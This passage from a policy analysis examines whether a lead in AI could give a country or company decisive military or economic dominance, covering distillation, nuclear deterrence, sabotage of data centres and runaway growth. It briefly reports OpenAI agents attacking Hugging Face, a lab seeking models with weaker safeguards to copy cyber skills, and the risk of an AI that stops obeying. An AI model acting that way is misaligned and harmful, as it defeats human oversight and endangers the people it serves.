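The follower's own research would keep it from falling as far behind. If that research alone made F grow at rate s, the ratio would be 1 + (g − s)/φ. With s = 1.5, the same fall in φ would leave the follower 11 months behind, with a ratio of 7. China has good researchers, so the original equation overstates the effect of cutting them off.

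### Abiri's case against a durable lead

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the speed of diffusion to argue against delaying AI safety rules. Many politicians think their country should secure its lead in AI before adopting such rules. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer.

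Abiri challenges the first assumption with a popular ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to the channels described above, and concludes that countries are accepting permanent risks in exchange for a temporary benefit.

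These percentages exaggerate how far the lead shrank, partly because MMLU had become an easy test for strong models by 2024. A lead remained on Epoch AI's index, which also includes harder tests.

Abiri is right that the lead from a particular advance lasts only months. But the United States has kept making new advances and has stayed in first place, so a lead can last even if a country has to keep renewing it. Abiri also concedes that even a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits.

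### Whether diffusion can be shut down

Abiri's data are from before American companies seriously tried to close the channels. The simplest way to do this is to keep the best models inside the company. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027. If they do, withholding a model will not have stopped others from reaching its level within a year.

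Secrecy also weakens a company's own compute loop, because a model without customers does not help to pay for the next data centre.

Denying access by country has worked less well, because a rival can go to whichever supplier is easiest. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. Anthropic reports that its safeguards spoiled the results and Z.ai gave up on Fable. But Z.ai's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Chinese companies can also learn from one another's open-weight models, which no American company can withdraw.

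According to the blog Interconnected, a complete end to distillation would probably be only a temporary setback. It would hurt independent Chinese laboratories most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own.

The strongest argument that followers will stop catching up concerns research done by AI. If AI systems make most of the discoveries, fewer people will know how the best models work, and so fewer will be able to spread that knowledge by changing employers or talking at conferences. In April Epoch AI described the benefit from research by AI as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and thought it could widen the gap within a few years even if each side's share of compute stayed the same. Some researchers at Chinese laboratories also suspect that self-improving AI will need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on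 distillation will not have.

A company that sells access to its AI also sells research help to its rivals. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to work on designing its models and to build training environments, and Z.ai used it to prepare and filter training data. An AI that does research is also easier to steal than a human researcher in one respect, because a thief who obtained its parameters could run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

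The evidence from 2026 favours Abiri for models that companies sell. Chinese developers kept up within months, and Khan's estimate implies they would be less than a year behind even without distillation. But most of the measurements predate the new defences, and a lag in public models gives little idea of how fast followers could copy a system they have never been able to use. Diffusion is most likely to fail if a company keeps its best AI to itself and that AI does most of the research. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold back stronger models, but people still led most of Anthropic's research in August.

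## Whether an AI lead can give decisive military superiority

The fourth premise of the winner-takes-all argument is that a lead in AI leads to dominance, and its strongest version concerns military dominance. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other respects large enough "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this definition in *Against racing to AGI* and doubt that the first country to build AGI would necessarily gain such an advantage.

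An ordinary military advantage is far smaller than a decisive one. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but it did not let Azerbaijan give orders to Russia. Even the United States cannot do that. It is 15 times as rich as Russia, but Russia can credibly threaten to answer pressure with nuclear weapons, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview by the organisation 80,000 Hours.

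*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue opponents even while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at one state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly fits Bostrom's definition.

For a lead in AI to go that far, five things must hold:

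- The lead is large at the moment when it matters.
- The leader turns it into usable weapons or intelligence before rivals catch up.
- The results stop nuclear powers from retaliating.
- Rivals do not attack or sabotage the leader's AI first.
- The leader stays in control of its own AI.

### The case for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would enormously speed up military research. Amadori and colleagues quote his prediction that armies without it would become "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones, better sensors, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks this advantage would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons.

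Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They point out that superintelligence would speed up the invention of all later weapons, so a rival that countered one would soon face another.

Supporters do not necessarily want a war. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Both plans depend on a lead so large that the other side sees no point in resisting.

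### Better AI against more weapons

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead in AI could give a country decisive military superiority. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level, a country can dominate any rival one level behind. It may be more plausible that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

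One reason is that wars depend on numbers as well as quality. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength comes mainly from having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. A formula that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 shows how much numbers can matter. When every unit can fire at every enemy unit,

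fighting strength = quality × number²

If one side's drones are twice as effective but the other side has 50 per cent more of them, the larger force wins by 2.25 to 2. A side facing three times as many drones would need each of its own to be more than nine times as effective to win. Real battles are more complicated than this calculation, and a country with better AI might also build drones faster. But China already makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so an American lead in AI models would have to make up for a Chinese lead in factories.

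Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that only an extremely rapid leap in capability could give the first developer a decisive advantage. If progress were gradual, other states would see that advantage coming and could copy the leader or interfere. Self-improving AI is the most commonly proposed source of such a leap, but the leader would still have to act before the follower made a similar one.

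### From model to weapon

Turning a discovery into a weapon takes time, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Even if an AI had a brilliant design for drone swarms, the country would still need factories, and its army would have to learn to use the swarms. People with different interests would also have to agree on thousands of small decisions, and Fearon doubts that intelligence alone could remove their disagreements.

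In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) strongly supports the view that an AI lead can be militarily decisive, but expects AI to make a disarming nuclear strike realistic only by the mid-2030s. That would require a lead of years, or automated factories that work much faster than today's. The American lead is currently several months.

Hacking can be much quicker, because an attacker can use a newly found flaw without building anything. Claude Mythos Preview, the best test so far, was unusually good at finding software flaws when Anthropic launched it in April 2026, and the company kept it from the general public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in cybersecurity the same month. scaling01 forecasts that Chinese companies will need about 11 months to match Mythos Preview's general ability.

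Anthropic used the interval for defence, through its Glasswing project. By November 2026 its public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck in Infosecurity Magazine. Only about 4 per cent of the flaws were therefore marked as fixed. The model found flaws faster than people could fix them. The repairs also helped Chinese users of the same software, so the United States was not the only country to benefit from its lead.

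A government that wanted to attack could have kept thousands of such flaws secret, so the Mythos case does not show the most damage a lead in hacking could do. But an attacker loses access when somebody repairs the flaw, and the victim can rebuild damaged computers. To dominate a country permanently, the attacker would have to follow up with something more lasting.

Code-breaking could give a leader intelligence just as quickly. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the American government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research,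 but they announced no pause in the statement.

A state that found a weakness in its rivals' encryption could secretly read their messages and might learn where their forces were and what they planned. It would lose this advantage once the rivals noticed and changed their encryption, or found the same weakness themselves. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

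### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after absorbing a nuclear attack. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it could destroy cities in return. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

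An attacker could escape this situation by destroying all the enemy's weapons at once, cutting the enemy's leaders off from them, or shooting down any that are launched. The table shows how AI might help the attacker, mainly following Pimpale, and how the defender could respond, mainly following Fearon and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

| Part of the deterrent | How AI might help the attacker | How the defender might respond |
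|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Radar satellites detect wakes, laser satellites see up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones follow | Drones that imitate submarines, weapons hidden on the seabed, patrols in large lakes |
| Mobile launchers | The same radar satellites track them | Decoys, camouflage, tunnels, attacks on the satellites |
| Command systems | Newly found software flaws confuse operators or delay orders | Isolation from outside networks, printed codes, backup channels |
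| Missiles in flight | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors wait in orbit | More missiles, decoys, unpredictable flight paths, smuggled bombs |

Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and laser satellites need clear weather. Both would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, so Pimpale thinks the attacker would need underwater drones to keep tracking it. Such drones cannot yet operate well enough on their own, though AI could change that. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

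The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything within minutes. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.22

With these invented but generous numbers, the attack leaves at least one submarine or launcher intact nearly four times out of five. Good missile defences would improve the attacker's odds, but nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real arsenal. An AI could simulate it, but the leader ordering the attack would have no way to check that the simulation was right.

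AI also helps the side that hides, because it can control decoys, create false satellite images and feed misleading data to the enemy's sensors. The Modern War Institute expects advances in finding and hiding to alternate quickly, so a decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognise while it lasts. Fearon cites an argument by Edward Geist, author of a book on AI and nuclear war, that enough decoys could make the attacker's problem impossible for any computer to solve.

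Isolation protects command systems against most hacking, and even Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over an enemy's launch-warning systems. A temporary failure would help only if the attacker destroyed the enemy's weapons before the system recovered. Some countries have also planned for attacks on their command systems. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Attacking such a system could therefore trigger the retaliation that the attacker was trying to prevent.

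### The price of interceptors

Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop, by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the country building missiles can afford to keep adding them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the country with better AI could build more interceptors than its rival could build missiles.

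This example requires a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale predicts that AI could cut military costs about tenfold. A tenfold cut would lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on making and launching their products, and the rest on research, development and administration. If AI made everything except production and launch free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three, and a $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. For a tenfold cut, AI would have to make production much cheaper as well. Pimpale thinks it could, because parts such as the sensors that satellites use to orient themselves cost far more than their materials. He also expects larger savings in defence than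 in commercial rocketry. Both points are reasonable, but the accounts alone do not support a tenfold cut.

Complete world domination also requires more than disarming China. In Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state has a decisive strategic advantage when it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the leader would have to be able to disarm the other eight.

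### How far the doubts reach

Fearon's argument is strongest for AI that people can roughly imagine. He notes that even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, predict a general's private coin toss or calculate the outcome of a war from information it did not have. He concedes that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders could defeat deterrence, but considers this fanciful.

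Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. For example, people once had no idea that viruses existed. This is a fair objection to ruling out a decisive advantage, but it gives no reason to think one is likely.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only give a lagging country time to protect its deterrent, and that without comparable AI it will not do so fast enough. If the leader kept inventing new sensors and interceptors for decades, today's hiding places for nuclear weapons would offer little protection. But the gap in AI would have to last or grow throughout that period. A follower that stays several months behind could use AI nearly as good as the leader's to develop countermeasures.

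An AI lead can give a country a large military advantage without enabling it to disarm its rivals. AI might help China destroy American bases and ships early in a war over Taiwan, or help the United States protect them. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground. A cyberweapon capable of wrecking a country's power grid could also be a powerful threat. Energy Secretary Chris Wright could therefore be right that the leader in AI will be the pre-eminent military power, even if no country achieves a decisive strategic advantage.

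Fear of the new weapons can also cause harm before any of them exist. Pimpale expects that governments that believe AI threatens their deterrents will build more warheads and leave themselves less time to decide whether a warning is real. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, even if the first strike they feared could never have worked.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from August 1945 to August 1949. It gained great influence but did not dominate the world. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States answered the blockade by flying in food and coal.

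One reason was that the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, with only a few dozen bombers able to carry them. It could have destroyed Soviet cities, but that might not have stopped the much larger Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Most Americans also wanted their soldiers home, and few wanted to start another war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but the American government did not carry them out.

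The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had passed its secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet test was mid-1953, but the test took place the next month. Aircraft collected radioactive particles from it, and some senior officials at first refused to believe the evidence.

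Only some of these reasons apply to AI. A company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it has, so AI itself would not be scarce in the way the early bombs were. Satellites, interceptors and drones would still be scarce, at least until robots could build them quickly.

Theft is probably a greater danger for an AI leader than it was for the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union still needed a huge industrial project to build a bomb from a stolen design, while a country that steals an AI model needs only chips to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level can withstand the best-resourced state hackers. They put AI companies at about level two or three.

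A future leader might feel less moral reluctance to launch a disarming strike. Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would make some governments more willing to consider it. A cyberattack might kill even fewer people.

The biggest difference from the American nuclear monopoly is that China and Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none before 1949. A country that led in AI would therefore need a much greater advantage than the United States had then to gain decisive military superiority. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can answer that AI can help to build better AI, whereas nuclear weapons did not help anyone develop better ones. That could make a lead in AI last longer than the nuclear monopoly, but only if rivals fail to copy the leader's advances.

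The period after the US nuclear monopoly was dangerous for the leader too. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think that if one state seemed close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because each state knows this, none should try to build one.

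The attacks would escalate. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. It might then secretly corrupt training data or cause chips to fail, so that the finished model performed worse than its owners expected. Next it could openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons. Missile strikes would come later, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary, and wider hostilities would be the last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues also think burying data centres for protection would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

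To keep such a standoff stable, they want governments to agree in advance which actions would trigger which response. They also want large data centres built far from cities and opened to inspection, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots.

The threat may not be credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author works at the research institute RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection applies less to secret cyberattacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues prefer. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even countries at war have carried out few cyberattacks with very large effects. AI might also make data centres harder to hack, which would leave missiles as the only option.

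There is also no obvious moment to attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's research within half a year, and a Chinese government that wanted to stop self-improving AI would have had trouble choosing when in that period to act. Countries can detect a rival's nuclear test from its radioactive dust, but they won't have that kind of evidence when a rival builds superintelligence.

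There is some historical evidence for both sides. Governments have sabotaged technology that frightened them. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the computer worm Stuxnet later damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. But neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but decided against it.

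Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over AI research that looked harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they cite the precedent of the United States risking nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller suggests that China might see no need for sabotage because it could be content to follow closely and exploit American discoveries.

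Even successful sabotage would probably only delay the leader, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and developers might learn to train frontier models across many small sites. But a delay of several months could be enough for a follower to catch up. Sabotage is therefore a serious obstacle to a decisive advantage, even if MAIM would not reliably keep the peace.

### Why a race for domination defeats itself

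*The Manhattan Trap* grants the assumptions of people who want to race and argues that they lead to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, China and Russia have every reason to stop an American project. If they can spy on it, they can steal the results and keep pace. If they cannot, they may attack it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war, and each has a flaw:

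- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win.
- It might hide the project, but satellites and spies would probably notice the chips, the electricity and the researchers.
- China might believe it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman compare the choice to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Then

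value of holding back = 10p
value of racing = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better whenever p exceeds about 11 per cent. This result depends on the low score for winning alone, which reflects the dangers of war, losing control of the AI and losing democracy at home. If winning alone were worth 9 points, holding back would be better only if p were above 50 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but at one stage of their argument they score mutual restraint and winning alone at 3 each, a race between both sides at 1, and losing at 0. With these scores, a country should race unless it is certain that its rival will not. They rely on deterrence and the further benefits of cooperation to make restraint the better choice. The case for restraint therefore depends on how bad winning would be, and on whether inspections can give each side enough confidence in the other.

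Whether an AI lead gives a country decisive military superiority also depends on whether that country can control the AI. An AI that could overwhelm every army on Earth would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if it stopped obeying. The very rapid progress that might produce a decisive lead would also leave engineers the least time to test safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that current systems already give cause for concern.

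A government might accept the danger anyway. Katzke and Futerman imagine that American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China builds it if they hold back. The leaders consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, so if they care only about national survival, they would go ahead. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues report that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

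If the AI did obey, a company, project leader or small group of officials that used it to gain a decisive advantage over foreign armies would have the same advantage over their own country's army, courts and voters. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, and that a project built quickly and in secret would leave the public little chance to prevent one.

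## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country might also dominate the others without threatening anyone, by becoming far richer than all of them combined. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in an essay for Forethought that he calls speculative. The essay is about which country would produce most of the world's output, and it leaves military force aside. Davidson later agreed with Sam Winter-Levy that he had overlooked nuclear deterrence.

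### How a larger economy could run away

Today a company can spend its profits on more machines, but the world's supply of workers grows slowly whatever companies spend. Davidson expects AI and robots to remove this limit. Once they could do intellectual and physical work, a factory could spend its profits on more robots and chips to run AI. These would produce more output, which would pay for still more robots. Some of the new labour would also do research that makes the next robots better. Davidson thinks growth would therefore become superexponential.

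As in the hyperbolic formula, the larger economy would then pull away. In Davidson's example, one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's. At 3 per cent growth a year, the larger country is 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until both economies double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and produces over 99 per cent of their combined output.

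In this example, the leader takes nothing from the follower, and the follower becomes richer than any country today. But the example requires growth to reach about 41 per cent a year and the follower to learn nothing from the leader. Davidson thinks the growth rate is possible, because an economy at the limits of technology might double in weeks. He is much less sure that the follower would learn nothing.

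### Why the leader needs more than half

Trade spreads machines and ideas, so growth in one country raises growth in others, and a group of countries that trade freely grows like a single large economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it stopped trading with them, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson also doubts that the United States could bargain its way to a larger share, since its threat to stop trading is weak if it would fall behind by doing so.

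He concludes that a country or bloc must already produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. A leader with only a narrow majority would take a long time to become dominant. With the hyperbolic formula, a leader that starts at 55 per cent of world output has to grow 36-fold to reach 90 per cent, while one that starts at 70 per cent has to grow only sixfold.

Davidson gets a figure of about 70 per cent of world output for the United States by comparing it with Britain, whose share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. In a footnote, he multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight. This raises it from 1:3 to 8:3, so the United States produces 8/11 of the total, or 73 per cent. He uses the ratio because multiplying the American share itself, now 25 per cent, by eight would give an impossible 200 per cent. The same calculation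 takes China from 20 per cent to 67 per cent.

Using the ratio makes sense, and it hardly changes the result for a share as small as Britain's. The comparison with Britain is weaker, because Britain's rise took 400 years and began more than two centuries before the industrial revolution. If industry only tripled the ratio, the same method would put the United States at 50 per cent. Britain also led most of the world in industry for decades, while the United States leads China in AI by several months.

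An alliance could reach a majority without any such rise. Davidson lists the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, whose shares add up to 50.5 per cent. The bloc would lose its majority if Australia left, though South Korea and Taiwan could add a little to its share.

### The price of breaking away

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by TSMC in Taiwan. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what these companies know.

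Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss of output from a break in trade. If the United States had more than half of world output and a break cut every country's output to a third, it would still have more than half and could go on to outgrow the others. It could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms, or reduce its trade gradually so that its output never fell.

The loss is easy to recover from only if growth is already extremely fast. An economy that shrinks to a third of its size needs 19 months to recover if it doubles every year, but 55 years if it grows at 2 per cent a year. The leader would need foreign chips and machines most while its growth was still accelerating.

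Davidson's example also assumes that every country loses the same fraction of its output. If the United States had 60 per cent of world output and lost two-thirds of it, while the other countries lost only one-third of theirs, its share would fall to 43 per cent, below the threshold.

### Copying and the German factory

Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technology. AI companies' rivals also copy them, and physical products such as robots are hard to protect because any buyer can take them apart.

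To stop its companies' technology from spreading abroad, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. When an American company sells a new technology abroad, it and its customer both gain, but other foreign companies may also learn how the technology works, which the seller has no reason to care about. The sale makes the United States richer but reduces its future share of world output, so a government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to make its own citizens poorer for a time.

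Davidson uses German factories to show how strong the incentive to trade would be. Suppose American companies have superintelligent AI. It would be most valuable in combination with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI would therefore tell German workers how to make advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany, where the government could tax the production.

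If several American companies competed to sell this advice, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. A single American seller could charge far more. Suppose a German company sells robots for €100 million and has no other foreign costs. If it pays €10 million for American AI, €90 million counts as German output. If it pays a monopolist €80 million, only €20 million does. The price of AI affects each country's share of world output as much as the location of the factories does.

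Banning such sales would cost American companies a lot of revenue, and they might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks the United States is too divided to make the effort by default, and that many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. He thinks it could still happen if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI and pursued dominance for its own sake. He considers a second route more likely, in which the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips until authoritarian countries have no access to advanced AI.

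The allies might also hesitate because some of them could be outgrown next. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that no bloc forms at all. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions or companies from breaking away. But a shared ideology is a weak guarantee when members could gain most of the world economy by leaving.

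Overall, he thinks the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He does not know whether any country would make that effort.

### Whether a head start could be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks copying by rivals would do much less to stop one country from pulling ahead. People spy, leak secrets and take products apart at human speed. If AI made a country's research 100 times as fast, the country would make 50 years of ordinary progress in the six months a rival needed to copy one of its products. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks once AI does the research.

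He concludes that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. It would need a head start of years, or perhaps only months. His example is Israel with a six-month lead and 5 per cent of the world's compute. He admits that in practice the United States, with over ten times as much compute, would catch up quickly, so the example works only if we assume the lead lasts.

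Davidson replied that followers would also have AI, which should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since somebody who copies a product starts with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that the followers' AI would be too far behind. In *AI 2027*, when the leading project is progressing at 100 times the normal speed, the AI of a project six months behind is not yet as good as the best human researchers.

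Davidson accepts that copying might then be too slow. But he expects the burst of software progress to end, and followers would soon afterwards have AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories took many more years to multiply, the followers could still catch up.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast physical industry can grow. A country with 25 per cent of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital has to triple its stock to match everyone else's. To do that in six months, it must double its stock every 3.8 months, even if the rest of the world builds nothing. A country with 5 per cent must double its stock every 1.4 months. Davidson guesses that physical capital would double in about a year just after AGI arrives. At that pace, the country with 25 per cent would have only 32 per cent after six months.

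Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI might go much faster by designing new kinds of machines, such as microscopic robots. He puts the chance that it could do this within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. Nobody has built anything like these machines, so his estimate depends on how much he thinks intelligence could achieve with few experiments.

Existing companies could also slow the leader. Davidson thinks ASML could demand a large share of the profits for its help, or wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could buy the company, steal its data or hire away its staff and suppliers. Davidson thinks that ASML keeps its secrets on offline computers and in its employees' heads, and that rebuilding its factories would take many months even with those secrets. That delay could erase a lead as long as America's current one.

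### Locking in a lead with resources in space

Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead. Its growth would slow once it approached the limits of what technology can do, and other countries would catch up.

Davidson thinks a leading country could avoid this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all the others combined. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, it would turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources, because other countries could copy its solar panels but could not collect the sunlight it was already using.

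This would preserve an existing lead but not enlarge it. To extend its lead, a country with 60 per cent of world output would have to take, say, more than 90 per cent of the resources. Davidson considers that plausible if being first brings a large advantage in space, but he leaves the question open. Other countries would also have a strong reason to stop the leader before it finished.

Follower countries might have plenty of time. Using all the sun's energy would require an economy to grow a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings, or 30 years if it doubled every year. A follower that reached space seven months after the leader would find almost everything still unclaimed, unless the leader kept it out by force, which would no longer be a peaceful route to dominance.

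### One company against the world

A company would find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals, because it can decide centrally what to sell. Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow everyone else.

To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before its competitors and buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying the government, or by sabotaging rivals. The company would then control nearly all the world's intellectual labour, but it would still need factories, machines and robots to produce physical goods.

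Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at $400 trillion, four times yearly world output. No company could buy more than half of that. Instead, he imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before another company matches its AI. If the capital consists of machines that can build copies of themselves, and it doubles every month, then

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

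which is more than everyone else owns. With Davidson's own guess of one doubling a year, the company would have just $1.7 trillion after nine months.

He later decided that the nine months should begin when the burst of software progress ends, because the company's AI would be much better by then and could design faster machines. That made the scenario more plausible to him, but he would still bet against it. In the versions he now finds most plausible, a company has about $250 billion of capital and a six-month lead. To reach $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every 17 days on average. The government would also have to let a private firm build more industry than the rest of the world.

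### The case against explosive growth

All these scenarios require growth far beyond anything in history. The economist Wim Naudé uses a common definition of explosive growth, growth in world output of at least 30 per cent a year. Most economists do not expect growth anywhere near that fast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14 per cent chance that, by 2030, AI will be able to run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots will do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that case, their median forecast for American growth by 2050 was 3.5 per cent a year, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent.

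They pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and robot factories take years to build, and that ageing populations and trade wars slow growth. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but less convincing reasons to expect slow growth in 2050, when companies would have had 20 years to put the robots to work.

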